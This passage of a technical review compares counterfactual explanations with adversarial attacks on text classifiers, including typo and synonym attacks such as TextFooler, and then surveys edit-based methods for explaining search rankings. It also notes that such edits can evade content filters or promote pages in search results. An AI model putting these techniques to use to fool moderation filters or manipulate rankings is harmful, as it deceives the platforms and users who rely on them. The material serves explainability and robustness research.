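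This account fits the contrast between "hated" and "lovved" well. A reader knows what it means to replace one verb with another, but an extra v has no meaning of its own. Still, the size of the edited unit is an unreliable guide to whether an edit is an explanation or an attack, because MiCE's change from "7/10" to "4/10" replaces only one character and readers easily understand it.

Editing a meaningful unit doesn't guarantee an explanation either. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Everyone knows what a pet is, but the change is a trick, because the number of pets has nothing to do with whether she can repay. He also points to attacks that deliberately change variables in a record that experts consider irrelevant, and to image explanations that don't rely on high-level concepts but that people can still understand.

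### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben agrees that the difference has to do with meaning, but defines it through the true label. With $y_{\text{true}}(x')$ for the true label of $x'$, his definitions are:

- A *counterfactual* to $x$ is an input $x'$ with $f(x') \neq f(x)$ and the smallest possible distance $d(x, x')$.
- An *adversarial* to $x$ is an input $x'$ with $f(x') \neq f(x)$, a distance below some limit $\varepsilon$, and $f(x') \neq y_{\text{true}}(x')$.

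The model's output on an adversarial example must be wrong, whereas its output on a counterfactual can be right or wrong. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original text, while an adversarial example only needs to be close enough for the attacker's purposes.

To show that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ, Freiesleben imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that never makes a mistake. The closest image to a given 3 that gets another label is a counterfactual, and it might be a 9 that resembles the 3. The classifier has no adversarial examples, because nobody can fool it. Likewise, a perfect sentiment classifier would change its label if "I loved the movie" became "I hated the movie", but not if it became "I lovved the movie".

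The argument refutes the claim that the two are always the same, but it doesn't provide a way to tell them apart for real classifiers, which make mistakes, because the search has no access to the true label. Freiesleben concedes that true labels are expensive to obtain or unknown. He suggests using knowledge of causes instead, so that a change counts as adversarial if it alters the output through a variable that has no causal influence on the right answer. However, he considers such knowledge very hard to get.

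He also explains why, for images, the closest input with a different label is so often misclassified. The training images cover a tiny part of all possible images, and images from different classes usually lie far apart. A search for an image close to a 3 but with another label is therefore likely to end in a region the training data didn't cover, where the classifier is unreliable.

Something similar happens with characters. "I loved the movie" has 17 characters, and replacing one of them with another letter or a space gives 442 new strings. A few are real sentences, such as "I moved the movie", but none seems to express dislike of the film. If a classifier changes its label to negative for any of these strings, it has almost certainly made a mistake. Expressing dislike takes more substitutions, such as the three needed to produce "I hated the movie".

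Freiesleben considers closeness the less important of the two conditions, but it matters for explanations. Suppose an edit changes "I loved the movie" to "I hated the film". The label changes, and a reader may think that "film" contributed. The closer edit, "I hated the movie", rules this out. An attacker doesn't have this problem and may even prefer a larger change, because adversarial examples further from the decision boundary tend to fool other models more often.

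Taken strictly, this condition excludes most edits that text editors produce, because the editors can't guarantee that no smaller edit would have worked. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, drop the condition and accept any close input that changes the output. Under their definition, every adversarial example is also a counterfactual.

### Sorting text edits by the true label

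The table applies these definitions to individual sentences, on the assumption that a sentiment classifier labelled each original correctly and then reacted to the edit as listed.

| Original | Edit | Model's output | True label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I loved the movie | I hated the movie | changes | changes | counterfactual, correctly classified |
| I loved the movie | I lovved the movie | changes | stays | adversarial |
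| I like this movie | I like this film | changes | stays | adversarial |
| The movie was awesome | The movie is awesome | changes | stays | adversarial |
| It is great for kids | It is scary for kids | stays | changes | error, but no counterfactual |
| I loved the movie | I adored the movie | stays | stays | no counterfactual |

Zhang and colleagues use the "film" and "awesome" examples to illustrate what they call risky behaviour, in which the model's decision on an edited text differs from people's. They print the edited sentence as "the movie was is awesome", but their program replaces words, so the "was" is probably the replaced word left in place. With or without the "was", the sentence still praises the movie, so a negative label is wrong.

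The true label also depends on the task. "The movie was is awesome", with both verbs, is still a positive review but is no longer grammatical. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives "She is go to the store" as a suitable counterfactual to "She is going to the store" in its instructions for a grammar task. An edit that breaks a verb is therefore an attack on a sentiment classifier but a good explanation for a grammar classifier.

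The assumption that the original label was right also matters. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels "Not bad at all" negative, and the typo "Not badd at all" changes its output to positive. The output has changed and the true label hasn't, but the output is now correct. By Freiesleben's definition this edit isn't adversarial, although a reader learns no more from it than from "lovved". With more than two labels, the output and the true label can also both change but not match.

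Some texts have no clear true label. The review whose rating MiCE lowered is probably still favourable. That would make the edit adversarial, even though the edit is one of the most informative in the literature.

### A typo as the closest counterfactual

A single edit can meet both of Freiesleben's definitions. If distance is the number of changed characters, any text that differs from the original has a distance of at least 1, and a one-letter typo has a distance of exactly 1. A typo that changes the model's label is therefore a closest counterfactual, though other one-character edits may tie with it. It is also adversarial if the true label hasn't changed.

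Pruthi and colleagues found such a typo for about half of the sentences that BERT had labelled correctly. For each of those sentences, an editor that perfectly minimised character changes could justifiably have returned a misspelling as the explanation.

If we count changed words instead of characters, replacing "loved" with "lovved" ties with replacing it with "hated", since each changes one word. Most word-level editors in effect reject misspelled words, which breaks the tie but doesn't exclude edits that get the wrong label.

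### Attacks that replace whole words

TextFooler, the synonym-replacing attack in Filandrianos and colleagues' comparison, uses only real words. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, define a successful attack on a text $X$ by two conditions:

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

An attack must change the label while keeping the similarity in meaning above a threshold. The definition of a counterfactual edit is similar, but it requires the smallest distance from the original text instead of a minimum similarity.

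TextFooler first ranks the words by deleting each in turn, as SEDC does. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 words with similar embeddings and keeps those that are the same part of speech. It puts each of these into the sentence and discards any that lower the sentence's similarity to the original too much. If some of the remaining words change the label, TextFooler picks the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning. If none does, it makes the replacement that most reduces the classifier's confidence and moves on to the next word.

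The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers on the original texts and under attack.

| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Full film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Sentence pairs | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

In one example, a reviewer complains about characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". An older kind of network then changed its label from negative to positive, although the complaint is the same.

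Jin and colleagues had people label 100 original and edited texts from each of two tasks. The two versions got the same label for 92 percent of film-review sentences and 85 percent of sentence pairs. Some of the disagreements are probably ordinary differences of opinion, but others reflect real changes in meaning. In one case they describe, the premise is "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis changes from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". The kid may be a boy, so the hypothesis no longer follows and "neutral" is the right label. If the classifier predicts "neutral", the attack has accidentally produced a correct counterfactual.

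Conversely, programs meant for explanation can produce attacks. One of them, CLOSS, got a classifier to accept an unsuitable passage by changing "commentators" in the question to "agreements".

An attack program can become an explanation tool when someone removes its restrictions. *R&R* (2021) notes that synonym swaps that ignore context make sentences unnatural, and that several later attacks therefore take their replacements from masked language models. One of these, BERT-Attack, considers 48 suggestions per word, according to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021). A masked model may suggest "hated" for "loved", so BERT-Attack needs restrictions on its replacements when it is used as an attack. Pope and Fern removed those restrictions when they used it for explanation.

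TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences to 11.5 percent with its similarity threshold and to 6.2 percent without it, but the edits made without the threshold preserved less of the meaning. In one sentence, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the threshold was on and with "diction" when it was off.

### Whether an error can explain

One defense of adversarial edits as explanations is that they are true of the model. If "film" changes the label and "movie" doesn't, the classifier treats the two words differently. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues, who found that adversarial examples arise from features of the training data that predict the label well but are easy to disturb. On this view, the model relies on useful information that people don't use, and the edit seems like a trick mainly because people don't use it.

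If so, the same edits should often fool different models trained on the same data. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving texts that had fooled one model to others. BERT correctly labelled 90.2 percent of full film reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, about the same as for unedited reviews. On sentence pairs that had fooled another model, BERT's accuracy was 67.7 percent, far below its usual 89.4 percent.

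On film reviews, TextFooler's synonym edits seem to exploit mostly patterns specific to one model, while on sentence pairs the models probably share some of the patterns they rely on. This is only weak evidence against the defence. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so its edits often lie just past the first model's decision boundary, where they are less likely to fool another model. An edit that works on only one model also still gives accurate information about that model.

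Developers can use this information. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) applied BERT-Attack to models that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. It reports cases in which a model associated particular words with particular answers, which suggests that it relied on biases in the dataset rather than on sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues turn such errors into a score. For every edit that changes the label, a person rates from 1 to 5 how well the new label matches their expectations, and the risk is

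$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (5 - r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the rating of edit $i$. Three edits rated 5, 1 and 2 give (0 + 4 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.3, on a scale from 0 to 4. An edit like "hated" adds nothing to the score, so the edits that make poor explanations for the reader of a review are the ones that count here.

The objection is that an edit can accurately explain the model without helping the person affected by its decision. Leemann and colleagues consider a bank whose loan officers use a model's score to help them make the final decision. An applicant who follows an adversarial recommendation may raise the score and still not get the loan, because the officers see that nothing relevant has changed. The researchers therefore want recommendations that change both the model's output and the true label, which they call *non-adversarial recourse*.

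Suppose a text filter removes a comment as abusive, and the commenter learns that it would have passed with one word misspelled. This doesn't tell the commenter what was wrong with the comment, and the only way to act on it is to evade the filter. It could still help the commenter contest the decision, one of the three uses that Wachter and colleagues listed, because it is evidence that the filter depends on spelling and so may not be judging abuse very well.

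Requiring the true label to change would protect the text's author from useless advice, but it would hide the model's fault from the developer. An editor could serve both people by returning the closest edit that changes the true label and the closest that doesn't, with a person deciding which is which. A second classifier could sort the edits beforehand, though it may share the original classifier's errors.

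Improving the model can also reduce the number of adversarial explanations. Leemann and colleagues ran three explanation methods and three attacks on records about students, borrowers and defendants. The true answers for the changed records were unknown, so they simulated experts with a program that took a majority vote among the five most similar known cases. If the vote went against a change, they enlarged it by 10 percent and tried again, up to five times.

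The attacks were often better than Wachter and colleagues' method at producing changes the experts accepted, partly because the attacks moved further past the model's decision boundary. Changing the distance measure made little difference. More accurate models gave less adversarial results on all datasets, and training a model to resist attacks also helped, most clearly on the student records.

This approach is harder to apply to text. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's edits to BERT's training data, BERT's accuracy under a new attack rose only from 11.5 to 18.7 percent on film-review sentences and from 4.0 to 8.3 percent on sentence pairs. Replacing a few words with near-synonyms could still change BERT's predicted label for most of these texts.

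## Editing documents and queries to explain a search ranking

A classifier labels each text separately, so an edit either changes the label or doesn't. A retrieval model scores each document, but the document's place in the list also depends on the scores of the others. If the first document scores 0.96 and the second 0.80, an edit that lowers the first to 0.85 doesn't change their order. Researchers who explain rankings therefore have to decide which changes to the list count as a flip. They can also choose whether to edit the document or the query.

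### What counts as a flip

Write $r(d, q)$ for the rank of document $d$ for query $q$, where 1 is the top of the list, and $d'$ for the edited document. Researchers use three main definitions:

- The document leaves the top-k: $r(d, q) \le k$ but $r(d', q) > k$.
- The document enters the top-k: $r(d, q) > k$ but $r(d', q) \le k$.
- Two documents change their order: $d_1$ ranks above $d_2$ before the edit and below it afterwards.

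*Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021), which explains recommended products, expresses the first definition as a margin. An item leaves the list when its score $s$ falls below the score of the item in place $k+1$, so it has to lose more than

$$\epsilon = s - s_{k+1}$$

If $k$ is 10 and the eleventh item scores 0.70, an item scoring 0.90 has to lose more than 0.20 to drop out of the top 10, while an item scoring 0.72 has to lose just over 0.02. Explaining why an item ranks near the top will therefore usually take a larger edit than explaining why one barely made the list.

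*Explaining Expert Search and Team Formation Systems with ExES* (2024) applies the first two definitions to a system that ranks people by expertise. ExES looks for the fewest changes to the query, or to the network of past collaborators, that would move an expert out of the top-k or a non-expert into it. For example, someone outside the top-k might find out the smallest set of new skills they would need to get in.

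The third definition best fits the question "Why P rather than Q?" because it names both the fact (P) and the foil (Q). *Why This, Not That?* (2026) applies it to recommendations by searching for items in a user's profile whose removal would put the lower of two recommended items on top. *RankingSHAP* (2024) rates the importance of features instead of searching for an edit, and it can also explain the order within the top-k or the position of a group of documents.

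The definitions can disagree about the same edit. A document that drops from third place to ninth falls below six others but stays in the top ten, while one that drops from tenth to eleventh falls below only one other but leaves the top ten. With $k = 5$, only the first document would leave the top $k$, so a flip rate for rankings means little without the value of $k$.

Many retrieval models score each document separately, so editing one document changes only its own score, while editing the query can change every document's score. In the earlier example, the query was (3, 4), document A at (4, 3) scored 0.96, and document B at (0, 5) scored 0.80. If an edit moves the query to (5, 12), A's score falls to 0.86 and B's rises to 0.92, so B ranks first even though neither document changed.

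### Removing sentences until a document drops out

*CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool that explains a ranking with several kinds of edit. The tool needs only the ranks that a retrieval model returns, not the model's internals. The demonstration uses monoT5, a version of T5 trained to predict how relevant a document is to a query.

CREDENCE explains why a document is in the top $k$ by finding a set of sentences whose removal pushes the document below rank $k$. Removing whole sentences, unlike deleting single words, keeps the remaining sentences grammatical.

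The tool scores each sentence's importance by counting how many of its words also appear in the query. It then tests removing single sentences, then pairs, then sets of three, and so on. Among sets of the same size, it tries those with the highest total score first. After each removal it reranks the edited document, and it stops when it has found as many explanations as the user requested.

CREDENCE tries all smaller sets of sentences first, so the first explanation it finds is always a smallest one. SEDC, which deletes words, guarantees this only for linear classifiers. CREDENCE can feasibly test every set because a document has far fewer sentences than words. For example, a 65-word passage with five sentences has 2,080 pairs of words but only 10 pairs of sentences.

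The number of possible removals still rises quickly with document length. A document with 12 sentences has 12 single removals and 66 pairs, so CREDENCE may have to rerank the document 78 times before it tries the first of 220 triples. A document with 57 sentences has 1,596 pairs and 29,260 triples. Each test takes fairly little compute with a model such as monoT5, since only the edited document needs a new score.

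Rorseth and colleagues illustrate the method with the query "covid outbreak", for which an article claiming that vaccines contain secret 5G tracking microchips ranks third out of ten. To explain why, CREDENCE removes the article's first and last sentences, and the article drops to rank 11. Each sentence contains both query words, so each has an importance score of two and the pair scores four. If the article had 12 sentences, CREDENCE would have found this pair on the 13th test, immediately after testing each sentence alone.

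When users write their own edits, CREDENCE reranks the edited document against only the rest of the top ten and the document that was originally eleventh, so the lowest possible rank is 11. If sentence removal works the same way, the article may have landed just outside the top ten or thousands of places further down, and the new rank would not show which.

The removed sentences also contain more than the two query words, so the edit doesn't show whether those words kept the article in the list. In another part of the demonstration, the user replaces "covid" and "covid-19" with "flu" and rewords the mentions of an outbreak, and the article again falls to rank 11. CREDENCE also finds a real article in the collection that is a near copy of the first, 75 percent similar, but ranks outside the top ten. Rorseth and colleagues think it probably ranks lower because it lacks "covid" and "outbreak".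 Together, these two results are good evidence that the first article ranked third because it repeated the searcher's words.

The guarantee covers only the number of sentences removed, so removing one sentence of 40 words counts as a smaller edit than removing two of five words each. It also doesn't prevent later explanations from containing unnecessary sentences. If removing the first sentence alone had been enough, removing the first and second together would presumably have been enough too, and CREDENCE could have listed that pair as another explanation. SEDC's rule of skipping such sets would prevent this.

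### Adding words to the query

CREDENCE can also leave the document alone and add words to the query until the document rises to a chosen rank. The words come from the document itself. CREDENCE ranks them by TF-IDF, a measure that favours words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others:

$$\text{TF-IDF}(w, d) = \text{tf}(w, d) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

In this standard form, $\text{tf}$ is how many times the word occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents being compared, and $\text{df}$ is how many of them contain the word. A word that occurs three times in the article and in none of the other nine gets 3 × log 10 ≈ 6.9. A word that occurs four times but is in eight of the ten articles gets only 4 × log 1.25 ≈ 0.9.

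In the demonstration, the user requests seven expanded queries that bring the article to second place or higher. "Covid outbreak 5G" puts it second, and "covid outbreak 5G microchip" puts it first. Neither "5G" nor "microchip" occurs in the other nine articles. Adding "5G" alone is enough to reach the threshold, so the listed explanations can contain more words than necessary.

These additions show what sets the article apart from its neighbours. They don't explain why it ranked third for "covid outbreak", because the original query contained neither word. Someone investigating false reports can use the new words to find similar articles. A search team would also learn that searching for an outbreak together with "5G" returns a conspiracy theory near the top.

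Rorseth and colleagues present CREDENCE as a demonstration and don't measure how often it succeeds or whether it helps users. The example shows how the method works, but not how often two sentences are enough.

### Changing the query to reverse two results

In *Counterfactual Editing for Search Result Explanation*, Xu, Lamba and colleagues (2023) discuss editing either the document or the query. They choose query edits for explanations aimed at searchers, who can change their query but not other people's web pages.

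Their method, CFE2, explains why one result ranks above another. If $s(q, d)$ is the retrieval model's score and $d_1$ ranks above $d_2$, CFE2 looks for a similar query $q'$ that reverses the order:

$$s(q, d_1) > s(q, d_2) \quad \text{but} \quad s(q', d_1) < s(q', d_2)$$

The method masks part of the query and fills the gap with other words, much as MiCE does with reviews. Suppose a page about the animal ranks above a page about the car for the query "jaguar running speed". Changing "running" to "driving" might reverse their order. The searcher then learns which word put the animal page first, and also has a better query if they wanted the car.

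A high flip rate is less impressive for query edits than for edits of film reviews, because a query has only a few words and each of them matters a great deal. Even a misspelling can reorder the results. An editor that replaced the whole query with the title of the lower document would probably reverse nearly every pair, and its edits would explain nothing. Researchers therefore also have to compare query editors on how small and how sensible their edits are. (Researchers sometimes make large query edits on purpose, to see what a retrieval model ignores, but then they aren't looking for the closest query.)

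According to Xu and colleagues, most earlier explanations of search results are factual, meaning they present evidence that a document is relevant to the query. Such evidence doesn't explain the order of two clearly relevant results. CFE2 explains why one document ranks above another.

### Finding the words a document lacks

Chandna and Sen (2026), in *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, address the case where a relevant document is missing from the results, which they consider especially serious in patent, legal and clinical searches. Removing sentences or reversing two visible results doesn't help in this case. Their method, CFIR, looks for words that would improve a document's rank if added. They intend it mainly for people who build search systems. If adding gendered words improved a document's rank, for example, the retrieval model might need debiasing.

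Like LIME, CFIR first trains a simple *surrogate*, a classifier that imitates the retrieval model for one query. It then searches with the surrogate instead of the retrieval model. The surrogate predicts whether a document is in the top-k, using only how often certain words occur in it. CFIR trains it on the top-k documents and an equal number of lower-ranked ones. Its vocabulary combines the ten most important words of each document, usually 150 to 180 words in total. CFIR judges importance by comparing each word's BERT embedding with the query's.

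CFIR then generates several edited versions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ of the document's word counts by minimising a loss with three parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{yloss}(c_i) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{dist}(c_i, d) - \lambda_2\, \text{div}(c_1, \dots, c_m)$$

The first part is lower for versions that the surrogate places in the top-k. It equals $\max(0, 1 - z)$, where $z$ is the surrogate's logit for "in the top-k". A logit of −1 gives a loss of 2, and a logit of 1 or more gives a loss of 0.

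The second part counts the vocabulary words whose frequency differs from the original. Chandna and Sen set $\lambda_1$ to 1, so under this formula an added word must raise the logit by at least 1 to offset its penalty.

The third part rewards variety. It is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are $1/(1 + \text{dist}(c_i, c_j))$. For two versions, this works out as

$$\text{div} = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + \text{dist}(c_1, c_2))^2}$$

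The reward mostly discourages duplicates, because it is 0 for two identical versions, 0.75 for two that differ in one word, and 0.96 for two that differ in four. CFIR generates three versions, discards any that reduce the count of an existing word, and picks one of the rest at random. The explanation is the list of added words.

### How often the added words help

Chandna and Sen tested CFIR on three collections. From each, they took 100 queries and five documents per query from outside the top ten, giving 500 query-document pairs per collection. They compared CFIR with two simple ways of choosing words to add. One adds the query words that the document lacks. The other takes the five main words from the five highest-ranked documents and adds any that the document lacks.

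They also reversed CREDENCE so that it added sentences containing query words instead of removing them. The table shows how often each method improved a document's rank on MS MARCO passages. The CFIR results are for a logistic regression surrogate. ColBERT and Splade are neural retrieval models that use BERT.

| Retrieval model | CFIR | Query words | Words from top documents | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
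| BM25 | 69% | 50% | 42% | 64% |
| ColBERT | 75% | 56% | 48% | 71% |
| MonoT5 | 82% | 52% | 75% | 71% |
| Splade | 80% | 49% | 71% | 75% |

For MonoT5, CFIR improved the rank in 82 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for words from the top documents and 52 percent for missing query words. But on TREC Robust, another of the collections, CFIR and the top-document words both scored 75 percent with MonoT5, and the top-document words did slightly better with Splade (74 against 73 percent). Copying words from documents that already rank well could therefore achieve much of CFIR's success with these two models.

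Chandna and Sen count every improvement in rank as a success, even a move from place 500 to 499, so these percentages are not flip rates by any of the top-k definitions. CFIR aims to get documents into the top-k, but the score doesn't show how often it succeeded.

Some of the figures for the simple methods are also hard to understand. BM25 scores a document by adding up the contributions of the query words in it, with a correction for length. Adding missing query words should therefore improve a passage's rank nearly every time, but the reported figure is 50 percent. With MonoT5, this method added 10 words on average, although the queries had only about six. Perhaps the count includes repetitions. CFIR's large lead over this method deserves some caution until these numbers are explained.

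### What a list of words leaves open

CFIR's explanations averaged about 8 to 19 words, depending on the collection, the retrieval model and the surrogate. For MonoT5 on passages, the average was 13 words, a fifth of a typical passage. Chandna and Sen say they want a sufficient set of words rather than a minimal one, so they don't limit its size.

The list doesn't show which added words improved the rank, and the BM25 results suggest that many didn't. BM25 matches only query words, so any other word CFIR adds just makes the document longer. With the logistic regression surrogate, CFIR added 17 words to the average passage for BM25, and about 42 percent of them were not query words. Unless they were other forms of a query word, they could not have helped. Removing the added words one at a time and checking the rank would take only 17 more runs and would probably shorten the list considerably.

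The words CFIR lists also don't form sentences. For the query "What is the role of lipid in the cell?", it gave "phospholipid", "fluidity", "storage", "triglyceride" and "fatty receptor". An expert can imagine a passage that uses these words, but CFIR doesn't write one. This is acceptable for BM25, which ignores word order, but MonoT5 takes order into account, so a well-written sentence about phospholipids might affect its score quite differently from a loose list. CREDENCE avoids this problem because its edits leave only sentences that someone wrote.

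The surrogate is a further weakness. If $k$ is 10, it learns from 20 documents but has at least 150 words to choose from. With so few documents, it can probably separate the two groups in many ways, and some of the words it relies on may be there by chance. The surrogate for MonoT5 had an accuracy of 86 percent, where guessing would give about 50 percent, so it learns something about the ranking. But it can't suggest a word outside its small vocabulary, and it can't represent word order or context.

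CFIR also optimises its edits against the surrogate instead of testing them on the retrieval model. This saves time, but prompted editors did much better when they could test several drafts. CFIR already generates three versions, so ranking all three and keeping the best would be an easy improvement.

Even so, a short list can point to a possible problem. For the query "what is a caret?", the words that improved a passage's rank with MonoT5 were "display", "diamond" and "weight". A caret is a mark used in writing and on screens, while diamonds are weighed in carats. The retrieval model may be failing to distinguish the two words, or the highest-ranked passages may be about carats because people often misspell the word. A developer could find out which by reading those passages.

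Three researchers with doctorates in information retrieval judged CFIR's word lists for 30 passages. They found most of the words intuitive, and more closely related to the document's topic than to the query. However, an intuitive list may still misrepresent the retrieval model, and the researchers didn't have to predict how a new edit would affect the ranking.

Chandna and Sen distinguish CFIR, which adds information that the document lacks, from attacks on search engines, which usually replace words while trying to preserve the meaning. PRADA, one such attack, improved the rank in 80 percent of cases with MonoT5, compared with 82 percent for CFIR. People could also use edits like these to promote a page, and *GEO-Bench* (2026) measures how well various methods do this when a language model does the ranking.

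### Which edit helps which user

Sentence removal is the easiest of these edits to check. The user sees the original document with a few sentences crossed out and can judge whether those sentences should have counted toward its ranking. In the "covid outbreak" example, they shouldn't have, because they only mentioned the topic and the rest of the article was false. However, sentence removal can't explain why a document is missing from the results, and it doesn't show which words in the removed sentences mattered.

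Word addition and query editing can both be used when a search misses a document. For example, a patent examiner might search for "zip fastener" and miss a relevant patent that uses only the term "slide closure". CFIR might report that the patent would rank higher if it contained "zip" and "fastener". From this, the search engineer can learn that the retrieval model doesn't connect "zip fastener" with "slide closure", and can train it on more synonyms. The examiner can't use this explanation, because nobody will rewrite the patent.

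A query edit shows the same gap by changing the query instead of the document. Adding "slide closure" to the query would raise the patent's rank, and the examiner can do that immediately. But CREDENCE takes the new words from the document it is explaining, so it can't suggest them to an examiner who doesn't know the patent exists. The engineer can use either edit, because they can test the system with patents known to be relevant.

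## Replacing words on a large scale to see what a retrieval model ignores

The ranking edits in the previous section are as small as possible while still moving a document up or down the list. A *non-minimal edit* changes the meaning of a query a great deal, to test whether the ranking changes at all. If searches for "a black dog on a beach" and "a white dog on a beach" return the same photos in the same order, the colour probably had little influence. A method that looks for flips would discard this edit as a failure, but here the unchanged ranking is evidence of what the model ignores.

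In *Conceptual Contrastive Edits in Textual and Vision-Language Retrieval*, Lymperaiou and Stamou (2025) made such edits for 22 text embedding models and for CLIP, which embeds images and texts in the same space. They replaced only whole words because they regard character edits as attacks with no basis in meaning.

### Colours, sizes and antonyms

Lymperaiou, Manoliadis and colleagues (2022), in *Towards explainable evaluation of language models on the semantic similarity*, had already tried this on 34,000 images. Each image's caption was the query, and a set of more detailed descriptions was the document. The models compared only the texts. The researchers replaced adjectives with antonyms, colours with clearly different colours, and size words such as "large" with their opposites. The table shows the results for the model with the highest Recall@1, the share of queries for which the right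 document ranks first. The last three columns show how the edits affected the right document's rank.

| Edit | Queries edited | Recall@1, all queries | Fell | Rose | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.31% | – | – | – |
| Antonyms | 31% | 15.13% | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| Colours | 47% | 14.52% | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Sizes | 31% | 15.19% | 37% | 28% | 34% |

Lymperaiou and colleagues conclude that the system responds almost the same way to sensible and distorted queries. The small drops in recall exaggerate this similarity, because more than half of the queries were never edited. If the edited queries started with the same recall as the rest, the colour changes lowered their recall by about 1.7 points, or 11 percent of their successes. Recall@1 also doesn't change when the right document drops from place 20 to place 200, and 85 percent of the queries had failed before any edit. The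 right document changed places for about 70 percent of the edited queries. It sometimes rose, because an edit can lower the scores of other documents even more.

An unchanged ranking can also be correct. If no photo in the collection shows a dog with a pink toy, a photo of a dog with a green toy may still be the best result for that search. A document with a large lead can also keep its place even when its score falls. So an unchanged ranking shows only that the model didn't need the replaced words to choose between the documents in this collection, and it might still use them in another.

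Other evidence from the study does suggest that the models pay more attention to objects than to their attributes. When people compared wrongly retrieved images with the queries, they marked details as wrong in 54 percent of cases and colours in 17 percent, but the kind of object in only 6 percent.

### Finding the most dissimilar replacement

Lymperaiou and Stamou extended the method to nouns, verbs and adpositions (words such as "in" and "towards"). Their queries were captions from a Flickr photo collection in which each image has five captions. The first was the query, and the model had to find the other four. The method has four steps:

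1. Collect all the words of one part of speech from the queries.
2. Match each word with a replacement that is as dissimilar as possible.
3. Replace the words in the queries, leaving the documents unchanged.
4. Compute new embeddings for the queries and rank the documents again.

The second step uses the kind of matching described earlier for word substitution, with a copy $T$ of the original words $S$ as the possible replacements. The weight $w_{st}$ is the similarity of words $s$ and $t$ in WordNet, which arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The shorter the path between two words, the closer their similarity is to 1. The task is to minimise

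$$\sum_{s \in S}\sum_{t \in T} w_{st}\,x_{st}$$

where $x_{st}$ is 1 if $t$ replaces $s$ and 0 otherwise, and every word gets its own replacement. Because the weights are similarities, the lowest total gives the most dissimilar set of replacements.

Here is a small case with invented similarities and, for simplicity, replacements that differ from the original words:

| | horse | truck | beach |
|---|---|---|---|
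| dog | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| girl | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| van | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

"Beach" is the least similar replacement for all three words, but it can replace only one of them. Of the six possible assignments, the best replaces "dog" with "truck", "girl" with "beach" and "van" with "horse", for a total similarity of 0.24. Replacing "dog" with "beach" gives a total of at least 0.25. With 20 words there are about 2.4 quintillion assignments, so Lymperaiou and Stamou use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one without trying them all.

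The edited captions don't have to make sense. For example, "two dogs on pavement moving toward each other" became "two tables on practice moving toward each other".

### Other kinds of edit

The researchers compared these replacements with several simpler edits. Most change every word of the chosen part of speech, but some versions change one word per caption.

| Edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
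| Antonym | several young people […] above a crowded beach | several old people […] above a uncrowded beach |
| Hypernym (more general word) | two dogs on pavement | two canine on paved surface |
| Hyponym (more specific word) | two dogs on pavement | two basenji on curbside |
| Permutation | the man with pierced ears is wearing glasses | the hat with pierced glasses is wearing ears |
| Deletion | two dogs on pavement | two on |

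The word "hat" in the permutation comes from the end of the caption, which describes the man's orange hat. Adpositions have no standard measure of similarity, so the researchers replaced them with others chosen at random. For example, a boy "in the blue shirt" became one "on the blue shirt".

Another edit swaps singular nouns with plural ones. It had little effect on most models, and Lymperaiou and Stamou infer that the models are partly insensitive to grammatical number. But in their example, "man" and "ears" trade places and each keeps its own number, so the edit tests word order again. Testing number would require changing "man" to "men", for example.

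### The Average Contrastive Effect

Captions contain more nouns than adjectives, so replacing all the nouns changes more words. To correct for this, Lymperaiou and Stamou divide the effect of an edit by the number of words it changes. Their Average Contrastive Effect (ACE) is

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|o - o^*|/o\,\big]}{n} \times 10^5$$

Here $o$ is the recall before the edit, $o^*$ is the recall after it, and $n$ is the number of words changed across all queries. The factor $10^5$ only makes the numbers easier to read. If recall falls from 0.60 to 0.45 after 8,000 replacements, the relative change is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, and the ACE is 0.25/8,000 × $10^5$ = 3.125.

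The table shows the lowest and highest ACE for Recall@1 among the 22 text models.

| Edit | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Adpositions replaced or deleted | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Adjectives reordered | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Nouns reordered | 0.09 | 1.96 |
| Verbs reordered | 0.01 | 6.46 |
| Adjectives deleted | 1.40 | 2.10 |
| Verbs deleted | 1.56 | 2.15 |
| Nouns deleted | 3.01 | 3.51 |
| Nouns replaced | 2.68 | 3.52 |
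| Singular nouns replaced | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Verbs replaced | 0.28 | 12.43 |
| Verbs made more specific | 0.76 | 17.40 |

Adpositions hardly affect any model, and reordering the nouns scores below 1 for 20 of the 22 models. Results for verbs vary too widely to generalize. For all models but one, simply deleting the nouns has more effect than using elaborate matching to replace them with dissimilar ones.

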